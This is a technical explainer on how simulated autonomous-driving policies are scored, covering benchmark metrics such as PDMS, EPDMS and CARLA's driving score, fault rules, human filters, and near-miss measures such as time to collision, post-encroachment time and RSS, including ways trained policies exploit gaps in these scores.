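# Scoring simulated driving for safety: per-step penalties for collisions, near-misses and traffic violations

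## What a driving score is and where it is used

A driving score is a number that grades how well a simulated vehicle drove. It normally rises with progress along a route and falls with crashes, close calls and broken traffic rules. Researchers score driving in simulation because a learning system needs far more driving, and far more bad driving, than anyone could allow on real roads. Simulation can also include situations too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a child running into the road ahead of the car, an example from *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017).

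The ego vehicle is the one being scored. The policy that drives it is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path for the next few seconds. Running the policy from a starting situation produces a rollout, which may last a few seconds or a whole route. Simulated time moves in small steps, often of 0.1 seconds. At that step size, a four-second rollout has 40 steps and, counting the start, 41 recorded states, the number *FlowR2A* (2026) gives for NAVSIM, a benchmark described below.

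Suppose the ego vehicle drives down a street at a steady 10 metres per second and scores one point for each metre. The reward is the score for a single time step, which is 1 if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, which is 40 if the rollout lasts 4 seconds. If a van is parked 30 metres ahead, and a collision subtracts 50 points and ends the rollout, the car gains 30 points before it hits the van and then loses 50, so the return is −20.

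Most training methods also shrink later rewards. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, so the return from the start is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, the crash at the thirtieth step keeps about three quarters of its weight and subtracts 37 points. With γ = 0.9, it subtracts about 2. Because the factor applies per step, 0.99 reaches five times further ahead in time with half-second steps than with tenth-of-a-second steps. This is why Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat a missing discount factor or step length as a warning sign in any paper that describes a reward.

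One rollout gives little evidence of how well a policy performs. Knox and colleagues define a policy's performance as its expected return over many starting situations, which in practice means averaging the return over many rollouts. Other fields use different terms for this measure. Control engineers minimise a cost, which is the return with its sign flipped, and researchers in evolutionary algorithms call it fitness.

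### The simulators and their traffic

CARLA is an open-source simulator of three-dimensional towns. It renders what the ego vehicle's cameras would see and fills the streets with computer-driven cars that keep to their lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid one another. CARLA is slow. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) sped up the code but still needed 32 hours on one graphics processor to train an existing planner on 10 million steps, which is fewer than 90 steps a second.

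nuPlan starts from recordings instead. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The simulator recreates a recorded scene and lets the policy take over from the human driver. In this closed-loop mode the policy's actions change what it observes next. An open-loop mode merely compares the planned path with the human's.

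*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that falls between those modes and uses a reduced version of the nuPlan recordings. The policy receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and outputs a path for the next four seconds without receiving any more. A simulated controller follows the path at ten steps a second. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) then grades the result from 0 to 1, combining collisions, road boundaries, progress, time to collision and comfort. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes the extended score in NAVSIM's second version, EPDMS, which also covers driving direction and traffic lights.

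GPUDrive and PufferDrive omit camera images to run faster, and represent traffic as boxes moving among lines. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues, 2024) reports more than a million simulation steps a second, excluding the time spent on learning. With learning included, *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts GPUDrive at 30,000 to 50,000 steps a second and its successor PufferDrive at around 300,000. Training on 10,000 recorded scenes took about a day with GPUDrive and takes about 15 minutes with PufferDrive.

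The score depends on the behaviour of other road users as much as on that of the ego vehicle. In the simplest simulations, the other road users replay a recording and do not react to the ego vehicle. If the policy brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb where the human driver carried on, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle. *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of that benchmark, cites earlier work and attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to unreactive traffic. Counting collisions in replayed traffic therefore requires some rule about fault. NAVSIM, which uses only replayed traffic, ignores certain collisions, such as those that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still.

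nuPlan offers reactive traffic in which cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap and the speed difference to the vehicle in front. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) argues that cars run by such a formula all behave alike, and replaces them with cars whose behaviour is learned. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes self-play in GPUDrive, where a single policy drives every vehicle in the scene, so the traffic drives only as well as the policy has learned to so far. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe their own trained drivers as extremely aggressive about reaching their goals.

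### Two meanings of "dense"

Reward designers call a score dense if it gives feedback at every time step, or if it is graded, with many possible values between very bad and very good rather than only pass and fail. These two meanings are easy to confuse.

Feedback can be frequent without being graded, and vice versa. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their comfort penalty is frequent but pass-or-fail. It applies at every 0.1-second step in which acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared, but within one rollout the deduction is the same for a slight excess as for an emergency stop. Their collision penalty applies rarely but is graded by speed, and is twice as large for hitting another car at 10 metres per second as for hitting one at a crawl.

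A score can also have both properties or neither. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) recommends keeping a separate penalty for the crash and adding a risk term that grows as time to collision shrinks, which gives graded feedback for as long as the danger lasts. GPUDrive's default reward is very sparse, giving 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

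Many recent systems score a whole four-second path at once. *FocusDrive* (2026), for example, uses a path's PDMS as its reward. This reward gives partial credit for progress, so a path that makes 90 percent of the attainable progress scores higher than one that makes 60 percent, but it is a single number that does not show where on the path a problem occurred. A path that comes too close to another car after half a second loses the same time-to-collision credit as one that does so after three and a half seconds.

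Frequent feedback helps a learner find out which action earned the reward. How much it needs this feedback depends partly on how much driving it can do. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that learning also works with sparse rewards if the learner has enough simulated experience and occasionally succeeds.

### Three jobs for one number

A score can train a policy, choose between candidate paths, or rank finished systems, and PDMS has been used for all three. It began as nuPlan's closed-loop score, which ranked planners. A rule-based planner called PDM used this kind of scoring while driving to pick the best of several candidate paths. Dauner and colleagues reimplemented the formula, named it after that planner and made it the benchmark score for NAVSIM, on which 143 teams competed in 2024. *FocusDrive* and *RAF-VLA* (2026) have since used it as a training reward. *RAF-VLA* describes reinforcement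 learning on planning rewards as the standard way to train driving models that combine vision, language and action.

When choosing between paths, a car on the road cannot directly compute a score that depends on the future, because the positions of its neighbours four seconds ahead are unknown. *DriveSuprim* (2025) trains a network to predict the components of the score instead. It narrows a fixed set of 8,192 paths to the 256 that look most promising, then chooses among those using finer predictions.

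To rank driving systems, benchmarks average the score over many scenes or routes. NAVSIM averages PDMS over recorded moments. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

### How PPO and GRPO use the score

Most of the training in the studies discussed here uses two methods. Both let the policy try actions and then make the better-scoring ones more likely, but the definition of "better" differs between them.

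Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares the result of an action with a forecast. The forecast comes from a second network, the critic, which is trained alongside the policy to estimate the future return from any state. In the parked van example, the van is 15 metres ahead one and a half seconds into the rollout, and the critic estimates a return of −30 from there on because this policy usually crashes. This time the policy brakes. It collects 1 point for the step, and the critic's estimate rises to −10. Ignoring the discount, the step turned out 21 points better than forecast (1 − 10 + 30). This difference is the action's advantage, and because it is positive, PPO makes braking more likely in similar situations.

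The method also limits how far one batch of experience can push the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same data often made destructively large changes to a policy, so they clip the gain. If the policy braked with probability 0.10 in that state, then at their suggested setting of 0.2, raising the probability above 0.12 in that round adds nothing to the objective. PPO suits rewards that arrive step by step. It is model-free, meaning it learns from experience without first building a model of how the world responds. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found model-free methods in more than 80 percent of about 100 CARLA studies.

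Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It came out of work on language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to *DeepSeekMath*. Omitting the critic is a considerable saving for language models because the critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which samples a group of paths from the same starting point, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

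Suppose four sampled paths score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the last because it leaves the road. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the advantages are roughly +0.76, +0.48, +0.48 and −1.72. Every action along a path receives that path's advantage, so one score per path is enough. Doubling all four scores would not change the advantages, because each one is the score's difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation.

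A policy therefore learns nothing from a group of equal scores. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this effect in language models, where all the advantages are zero if every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails. In driving, if all the sampled paths leave the road and score 0, the policy cannot learn which came closest to staying on it. Graded scores make such ties rarer, but they do not help with a hazard that none of the sampled paths meets.

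### Why a flaw matters more under optimisation

Knox and colleagues remark that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. A score with a gap can still rank planners tolerably well if they weren't trained on it. For example, planners that imitate human drivers mostly keep to the correct side of the road because people do, whether or not the score penalises driving on the wrong one. When planners are trained to maximise the score itself, that reason for good behaviour weakens, and any behaviour the score doesn't measure can get worse. The extreme case is a loophole, where a policy scores well by driving in a way the designer did not want.

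PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners before and after reinforcement learning. When the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive was trained with PDMS as its reward, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while a separate measure of direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Its shortfall from perfect compliance therefore grew by more than half. The larger version showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

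Choosing paths by score can have the same effect even when the network's weights don't change. Zhu and colleagues examined a system that searches at driving time for the path with the highest predicted PDMS. As the search went on, its top-scoring candidates had higher PDMS but lower direction compliance.

Not every planner trained on PDMS drifts this way. NoRD's score rose from 0.738 to 0.846, and its direction compliance rose from 0.946 to 0.963. Zhu and colleagues point to NoRD's weak starting point, which left room for nearly everything to improve at once. NoRD also picks its paths from a fixed, human-derived set, which may have excluded stranger ones.

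## Choosing which violations to count and when each has occurred

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues deliberately left driving direction out of PDMS. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, they report that they built terms for driving direction, speed limits and traffic lights, then omitted all three. The direction and speed terms had technical problems or made little difference. The traffic-light term failed because labels in the recordings frequently made the human driver appear to run a red light. A simulator can count only the violations that its data let it detect.

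Training rewards in research papers cover even fewer violations. In their review of about 100 CARLA papers, Delavari and colleagues list 72 that penalise collisions, 38 that penalise drifting from the lane centre or the planned path, 9 that penalise leaving the road and 5 that penalise crossing lane markings. Only 7 penalise traffic-rule violations such as running red lights or stop signs, and another 4 end the drive at such a violation without a listed penalty. The review also lists 13 papers with a speed penalty, but that figure is hard to interpret because the review's definition covers penalties for both speeding and standing still.

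The table compares four widely used scores. The CARLA column follows *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules of the simulator's public ranking. The EPDMS column follows the definition in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) used the same name for a slightly different score, which added traffic lights, lane keeping and a second comfort test to the original NAVSIM terms. It argued that the original terms missed part of what driving requires and could lead to unsafe behaviour.

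| What the score counts | CARLA driving score | nuPlan closed-loop score | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | All, at separate rates for pedestrians, vehicles and static objects | At-fault only, milder for static objects | At-fault only, milder for static objects | At-fault only, milder for static objects |
| Leaving the drivable area | That stretch earns no credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
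| Wrong-way driving | No separate term | Yes | No | Yes, outside junctions |
| Red lights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stop signs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Speeding | No | Yes | No | No |
| Straying from the lane centre | No | No | No | Yes, outside junctions |
| Harsh motion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, two tests |
| Short time to collision | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
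| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Passing a stopped school bus | No | No | No | No |

A policy trained to avoid only the violations in one column can commit any others without losing points. For example, Jaeger and colleagues modelled their training reward closely on CARLA's driving score but added a penalty for speeding because the score has none.

### Collisions and the edge of the road

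nuPlan and NAVSIM represent each road user as a rectangle seen from above. A collision occurs when the ego vehicle's rectangle overlaps another one. NAVSIM's recordings give positions only twice a second, so the simulator interpolates them and checks for overlap ten times a second.

An overlap test registers a collision whether the ego vehicle touches something at walking pace or hits it at 50 km/h. An early CARLA benchmark, described in CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, therefore counted only collisions above a certain force of impact. The current scores vary the penalty by what the ego vehicle hit. CARLA deducts most for a pedestrian, less for a vehicle and least for a static object. PDMS drops to zero for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, but only halves for a single collision with something like a traffic cone.

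None of these distinctions measures how badly a crash would hurt someone. *HABIT*, a pedestrian benchmark that runs in CARLA, estimates this with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which level 3 means a serious injury. Planners such as InterFuser had zero collisions per kilometre on CARLA's leaderboard but 5.24 per kilometre on *HABIT*, with an 11 percent risk of an injury at level 3 or above. The benchmark also counts unnecessary braking, which a collision count does not include. The planners braked unnecessarily in 64 percent of cases where pedestrians were just standing about.

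The drivable-area test in NAVSIM checks the four corners of the ego vehicle's rectangle. If any corner leaves the mapped lanes, junctions and parking areas at any step, PDMS is zero for the whole path. Even the human drivers fail this test in 3 percent of scenes in the unfiltered recordings, and Dauner and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a rectangle that is larger than the real car. The test can also miss a car that straddles a traffic island, because all four corners stay on the road.

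CARLA penalises the same behaviour much less. It gives no credit for the off-road part of the route but deducts nothing further. A car that cuts 50 metres across a pavement loses only the credit for those 50 metres, provided it hits nobody.

Driving on the wrong side needs its own test, because an oncoming lane is still drivable road. EPDMS adds up how far the car travels against the traffic in any one second while its centre is in an oncoming lane. According to *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2025), the score stays the same if this distance is under 2 metres, halves if it is between 2 and 6 metres, and drops to zero at 6 metres or more. Because the window is one second long, these thresholds work as speed limits. A car moving at 1.5 metres per second passes however long it stays in the oncoming lane, while one that travels at 6 metres per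 second (about 22 km/h) for a single second scores zero. Junctions are exempt, since turning cars have to cross other lanes.

### Red lights, stop signs and speed limits

EPDMS marks each red light as an area on the map and records a violation if any corner of the ego vehicle is inside that area while the light is red. *EPDMS Metrics*, Autoware's adaptation of the score for its open-source driving software, uses the stop line instead. It records a violation if the ego vehicle's outline overlaps the line at all while the signal for the vehicle's intended direction requires a stop.

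The two tests can give different results for a car that enters on green and is still clearing the junction when the light changes. If the marked area extends into the junction, the EPDMS test counts a violation. Autoware's does not, because the car is already past the line. But a car that stops with its front wheels just over the line fails Autoware's test, even though it goes no further.

Signs are harder because the data often omit them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found traffic lights or signs in 65 percent of NAVSIM's 12,147 test scenes. The benchmark does not label these objects, so they trained a detector to find them. One of their examples is a junction with a green light and a no-right-turn sign. A planner that turned right there would not be penalized for ignoring the sign, because none of the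 EPDMS terms depends on signs.

For stop signs, the simulator also has to keep track of the car's speed on the approach, because crossing the line is a violation only if the car did not stop first. The designer must decide how slow counts as stopped and how close to the line the car must stop. If a four-second rollout begins just after the car has stopped, the car looks like one that never stopped, unless the score also receives its earlier motion. Of the four scores, only CARLA's includes stop signs, and it grades whole routes rather than short rollouts.

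The speeding test is simpler, since it compares the car's speed with the limit for its lane at each step. nuPlan gives a graded score for speeding rather than a pass or fail. PDMS has no speeding term, but speeding does little to raise a planner's score, because PDMS measures progress against a reference planner whose target speed never exceeds the limit and gives no extra credit for going further than the reference.

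CARLA also penalizes driving too slowly. Once per quarter of the route, it deducts points if the ego vehicle is too slow compared with nearby traffic. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* does not include this penalty among its infractions. A weakness of basing a speed penalty on other drivers is that a car can avoid it by keeping up with speeding traffic.

### Lane position and harsh motion

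*Hydra-MDP++* penalised any departure from the lane centre, however brief. Cao and colleagues relaxed the test to allow ordinary lane changes. They record a violation only if the car's centre stays more than 0.5 metres from the nearest lane centre for more than 2 continuous seconds. They wanted to discourage cars from lingering between lanes or starting a lane change and then hesitating.

The limit still penalises slow lane changes. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car is more than half a metre from both centres for the middle 2.5 metres, and must cover that distance within 2 seconds. A gentle lane change on an empty road would fail. Autoware avoids this by suspending the test while a turn signal is on, and for a second before and after. It also exempts slow queues. Both versions switch the test off at junctions. NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* explains that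 the mapped centre lines there often do not match the markings on the road.

The comfort test uses limits that nuPlan derived from human driving. Autoware lists them as 2.40 metres per second squared for forward acceleration, 4.05 for braking and 4.89 for sideways acceleration. Other limits cover how sharply the car turns and how abruptly its acceleration changes. A car that exceeds any limit at a single step loses all its credit for comfort, even if it braked hard to avoid a child. The comfort term therefore has to carry much less weight than the collision penalty, or it will discourage emergency stops.

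EPDMS extends this test by attaching 1.5 seconds of the human driver's earlier motion to the start of the planned path, so that a plan beginning with a jolt fails. It also compares successive plans from the same planner. The planner loses credit if the plans' accelerations over the shared period typically differ by more than 0.7 metres per second squared, because a car following such plans would jerk from one to the next.

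### Who was at fault

Overlapping rectangles show that two road users collided, but not whether the ego vehicle should lose points. nuPlan and NAVSIM blame the ego vehicle in three situations: it hits something stationary, its front hits anything at all, or its side makes contact while it is in a junction or straddling lanes. Autoware's version sets out the decision as a sequence that stops at the first match:

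1. If the ego vehicle is standing still, it is not at fault.
2. If the other object is stationary, the ego vehicle is at fault.
3. If the other object is behind the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle is not at fault.
4. If the ego vehicle's front bumper made contact, it is at fault.
5. Any remaining contact is from the side, and the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was straddling lanes or had left the drivable area.

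Replayed traffic makes a rule like this necessary, but this one also excuses crashes that the ego vehicle caused. If the ego vehicle moves into the next lane a few metres ahead of a faster car, and that car runs into its rear, most people would blame the driver who cut in. The third step, however, clears the ego vehicle because the other car is behind it. Similarly, if the ego vehicle pulls out across a lane and stops in front of an approaching van, the first step clears it, even if the van hits its front bumper.

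A policy trained to avoid only at-fault collisions has little reason to avoid either crash. The time-to-collision term offers limited protection because it also excludes vehicles behind the ego vehicle and moments when the ego vehicle is stopped. Such a policy could also learn to brake sharply whenever it is uncertain, because a resulting rear-end collision would count as the following driver's fault.

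CARLA's criteria count collisions regardless of fault. If another car hits a stopped ego vehicle at a red light, the score falls as much as if the ego vehicle had hit the car ahead. This gives a policy a reason to brake early and leave room when changing lanes, but it may also teach the policy not to stop when another car is close behind, even when it should. It also adds noise to comparisons, since some planners will lose points for crashes that no driver could have prevented.

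CARLA's choice is easier to defend than the same choice in replayed traffic, because its cars try to avoid one another. Still, Jaeger and colleagues note that traffic under the leaderboard's version 2.0 drives at up to 80 km/h, two to three times faster than before, which leaves less time to react. NAVSIM's second version introduced cars that react to the ego vehicle, but its pedestrians still follow their recorded paths, so it cannot simply drop the fault rule. Where most traffic reacts, reporting both at-fault collisions and all collisions would reveal a planner that provokes crashes without being blamed for them.

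### The human filter

EPDMS scores most of its terms twice, once on the planner's path and once on the human driver's path in the same scene. If the human scores zero on a term, the planner gets full marks for that term, whatever it did. Otherwise the planner keeps its own score.

The argument for the filter is that the tests sometimes penalise human driving that was correct. Cao and colleagues describe a scene in which a truck hides the signal for a right turn and the dataset lists the light as red, although neighbouring video frames show that it was green. The human driver turned right, and without the filter a planner that did the same would score zero for the scene. NAVSIM's documentation describes a driver who briefly enters the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. In a third scene, the human takes a narrow turn close to a stationary car, which is safe and normal but violates the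 time-to-collision limit.

Filtering also wastes less data than the earlier remedy. For its main training and test sets, NAVSIM had discarded scenes in which the human's PDMS was below 0.80, so those scenes could not be used to assess anything else about a planner. With the filter, a faulty label affects one term and the others still count. The filter also makes a traffic-light term usable with the kind of labels that kept such a term out of PDMS.

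The main objection is that the filter does not separate labeling errors from real violations by the human driver. If the human really did run the red light, a planner can run it too without penalty. Human drivers also follow too closely and cut corners, and in those cases the filter removes the penalty for a planner that does the same.

The filter also permits more than Cao and colleagues describe. They say it applies when the human commits the same violation as the planner, but the formula compares only the scores for the term. In the narrow-turn example, the human passed close to a parked car, so the planner gets full marks for time to collision throughout the four seconds, even if it also narrowly misses a cyclist to whom the human gave plenty of room.

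The filter can also remove the penalty for a more serious violation but not for a milder one, because it applies only when the human's score is exactly zero, and some terms can also be 0.5. If the human passes a parked van in the oncoming lane at 5 metres per second, the direction term is 0.5, so the filter doesn't apply and a planner that copies the manoeuvre loses half its score. If the human does it at 7 metres per second, the term is zero, so the filter applies and the planner loses nothing.

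When EPDMS is used as a training reward, the policy learns nothing about a rule from scenes where the filter applies to that rule's term, because every path gets full marks for it. Many of these scenes contain obstacles, tight gaps and confusing signals, so they are not a random sample. Anyone who relies on the filter should record how often it applies to each term, look at a sample of those scenes, and report the score with and without it.

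### Rules without a simple test

Yielding is among the most common duties in traffic, but none of the four scores has a general term for it. Testing for it requires knowing who had priority and whether the other driver had to brake or swerve. Replayed traffic allows a rough test, because a recorded car cannot brake for the ego vehicle, so a failure to yield tends to show up as a collision or near-miss. Reactive traffic is more realistic but can hide the failure, because the other car brakes to let the ego vehicle in, no collision follows, and the drive gets no penalty.

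One reward in the review by Delavari and colleagues comes closer by measuring the time between the ego vehicle leaving the area where two paths cross and the other car arriving there. A designer who uses it still has to set a minimum acceptable gap and add the priority rules for each junction, since a driver who had the right of way is not at fault for a small gap.

CARLA's current criteria include failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, with the same weight as running a red light. This rule is hard to combine with others because obeying it can mean breaking them. To let an ambulance through, a driver may pull half out of the lane or mount the edge of the pavement. In EPDMS, the first action can remove the lane-keeping credit and the second sets the whole score to zero, unless the recorded driver failed the same tests.

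A score may omit a traffic rule entirely, such as the rule on stopping for school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, and on an undivided road this usually applies to oncoming traffic too. To test for violations, a simulator would need data on whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing and whether a barrier divides the road. NAVSIM's collision test sorts moving road users into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, so it does not distinguish a school bus from a van.

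A planner that drives past an oncoming bus at a safe distance can earn a full PDMS score. A planner that stops and waits loses its progress credit, which is five twelfths of the score, because progress is measured against a reference planner that has no rule about buses and would have driven on. In EPDMS, the human filter restores that credit if the recorded driver made no progress at all, but a planner that drives past the bus gets the same credit.

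## Measuring near-misses

A collision penalty is the same whether a car misses a cyclist by 20 centimetres or by two metres. Collisions are also too rare for the penalty to teach a policy much. If a policy crashes in one rollout out of 1,000 and trains on batches of 200 rollouts, about four batches in five contain no crash. Near-misses are more common, so a score that measures them can penalise dangerous driving before the car hits anything.

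Near-misses have no official definition that designers can copy. Abouelazm and colleagues noted in their 2024 review that existing vehicle safety standards, such as ISO 26262, do not define safety in a form that a reward could use. Most designers have borrowed their measures from traffic engineering.

### Conflicts as a stand-in for crashes

Traffic engineers also have too few crashes to work with. A junction may need years of records before its crash rate is reliable, so they count conflicts instead. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a software manual from the US Federal Highway Administration, defines a conflict as two vehicles on a collision course where one must take evasive action. In the 1980s, the agency published guidelines for counting conflicts by eye. *HERMES* (2026) argues that conflicts and crashes have related causes and that conflicts happen far more often.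 *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, applies this argument to automated vehicles. It cites an estimate that confirming their safety from crashes alone would take decades of data.

SSAM counts conflicts in simulated traffic, which is close to what a driving score does. To check it, FHWA modelled 83 intersections in British Columbia during the morning peak and compared the simulated conflicts with real crash records. According to the manual, such measures "correlate to some degree" with past crashes at intersections, but *PRISA* (2026) describes the correlation at signalised intersections as significant.

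*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) disputes how much such correlations establish, arguing that they change with the setting, the threshold and the study design. Researchers disagree about which time to collision between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds signals danger, and many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper accepts these measures for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating how many crashes will follow. The U.S. Department of Transportation set a similar standard for its own method, which had to rank junction designs correctly but did not have to match their crash counts.

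A driving score mainly needs to rank paths or policies. But the evidence linking near-misses to crashes comes from comparing places where people drive, and the link may not hold for a policy trained to reduce near-misses. The policy could learn to keep a generous distance from the car in front, which lowers its near-miss count, but still hit pedestrians whom the measure doesn't register until too late.

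### Time to collision and required deceleration

Time to collision (TTC) dates from work by Hayward in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). For a car approaching another from behind, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v − u)

Here d is the gap, v the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, they never meet and TTC is infinite. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, gaps of 18, 9 and 3 metres give TTCs of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds.

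Required deceleration, also called the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the constant braking that would just prevent contact if the front car kept its speed:

required deceleration = (v − u)² / 2d

For the same three gaps, the required deceleration is 1, 2 and 6 metres per second squared. It depends on the square of the closing speed, so it can differ between situations with the same time to collision (TTC). A car moving at 2 metres per second towards a stopped car 3 metres ahead has a TTC of 1.5 seconds and needs to brake at 0.67 metres per second squared. A car moving at 20 metres per second with 30 metres left has the same TTC but needs to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop.

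*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics, cites 3.4 metres per second squared as a standard highway threshold for this measure. The comfort test in nuPlan allows braking at up to 4.05 metres per second squared, so a driver can resolve some of these "near-misses" by braking within the comfort limit.

Average required deceleration is hard to interpret because the gap between vehicles is in the denominator, so the value grows without limit as they approach contact. *SceneFactory* reports mean peak values between 27.8 and 58.7 for its trained policies on dry and moderately wet roads. The dry road has a friction coefficient of 1.1, which limits real braking to about 11. A few encounters where vehicles almost touch can dominate such a mean, and the tests let vehicles keep driving after a collision. The share of drives that exceed a threshold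 would be easier to interpret.

### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there:

PET = arrival time of the second road user − departure time of the first

If the ego vehicle clears a crossing point 3.0 seconds into a rollout and a van reaches it at 3.4 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.4 seconds. PET uses observed times, so it needs no assumption about anyone's future speed. But nobody can calculate it until the second road user arrives. By then, several seconds have passed since the ego vehicle decided to pull out, and training has to assign the penalty to the right earlier action.

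*HERMES* cites a finding that PET was generally more robust than TTC when software extracted both automatically from traffic, though both were less reliable than values from exact trajectories. A simulator has exact positions for its own traffic, but replayed recordings carry over any errors in the original tracking.

### The RSS following distance

TTC and required deceleration both assume that the car in front will keep its speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye introduced in 2017, assumes that it may brake as hard as it can. Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, describe RSS as a mathematical model of five common-sense rules among drivers. Its minimum following distance is:

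d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at only b. The front car brakes at B. The distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's.

If one car follows another at a distance of 5 metres and both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), their closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. This RSS example assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared during that time, and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second before it responds, then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres. The safe distance is about 79 metres, nearly 16 times the actual gap.

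The required distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the distance falls to 39 metres. A driver who keeps a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at this speed, breaks the rule at 4 m/s² but satisfies it at 6 m/s². Reports of RSS violations should therefore include the values of all four parameters.

### How well the measures pick out collisions

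Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, tested these measures on 1,656 four-second scenes from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents. They measured how often each one rated a scene with a collision as riskier than a scene without one. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. TTC, projected forward from the current motion, was right 68.5 percent of the time, PET 66.7 percent and RSS 52.9 percent. Their own measure, FutureRisk, which combines a physical estimate of the time needed to react with learned corrections, reached 79.3 percent.

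Luo and colleagues attribute RSS's poor result to a fixed safety distance that is too conservative to distinguish the scenes that end in contact. RSS describes the distance at which a crash becomes possible in the worst case, and most drivers who follow too closely do not crash. Still, among the scenes without a collision, RSS tracked how hard anyone had to brake or swerve better than any other measure, including FutureRisk, although the correlation was only 0.36.

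The study also showed that measuring over a fixed window can miss a likely collision. One version of TTC checked only whether the recorded paths overlapped within the four-second window. In one scene, a planner's distance to another road user shrank from 57.8 to 3.4 metres and was still shrinking at about 4 metres per second when the window ended. That version registered no risk because contact had not yet happened. A score for short rollouts should project the motion beyond the last step, or a policy can avoid the penalty by delaying a crash until after the rollout ends.

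### Turning time to collision into a penalty

The simplest penalty is a fixed deduction whenever TTC falls below a threshold. With a deduction of 1 and a threshold of 2 seconds, TTCs of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds receive penalties of 0, 1 and 1. Lowering the threshold to 1 second changes the penalties to 0, 0 and 1. With either threshold, a policy whose TTC is well below it doesn't reduce its penalty by increasing TTC slightly.

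Thresholds also let tiny differences decide the score. Luo and colleagues took a path that ended in a collision and shifted it sideways in small steps. The overlap version of TTC went from its maximum to zero between two paths 2 centimetres apart. FutureRisk changed smoothly, but by no more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 across shifts ranging from a collision to 6 metres of clearance. Such a small change gives a policy only a weak incentive to move away.

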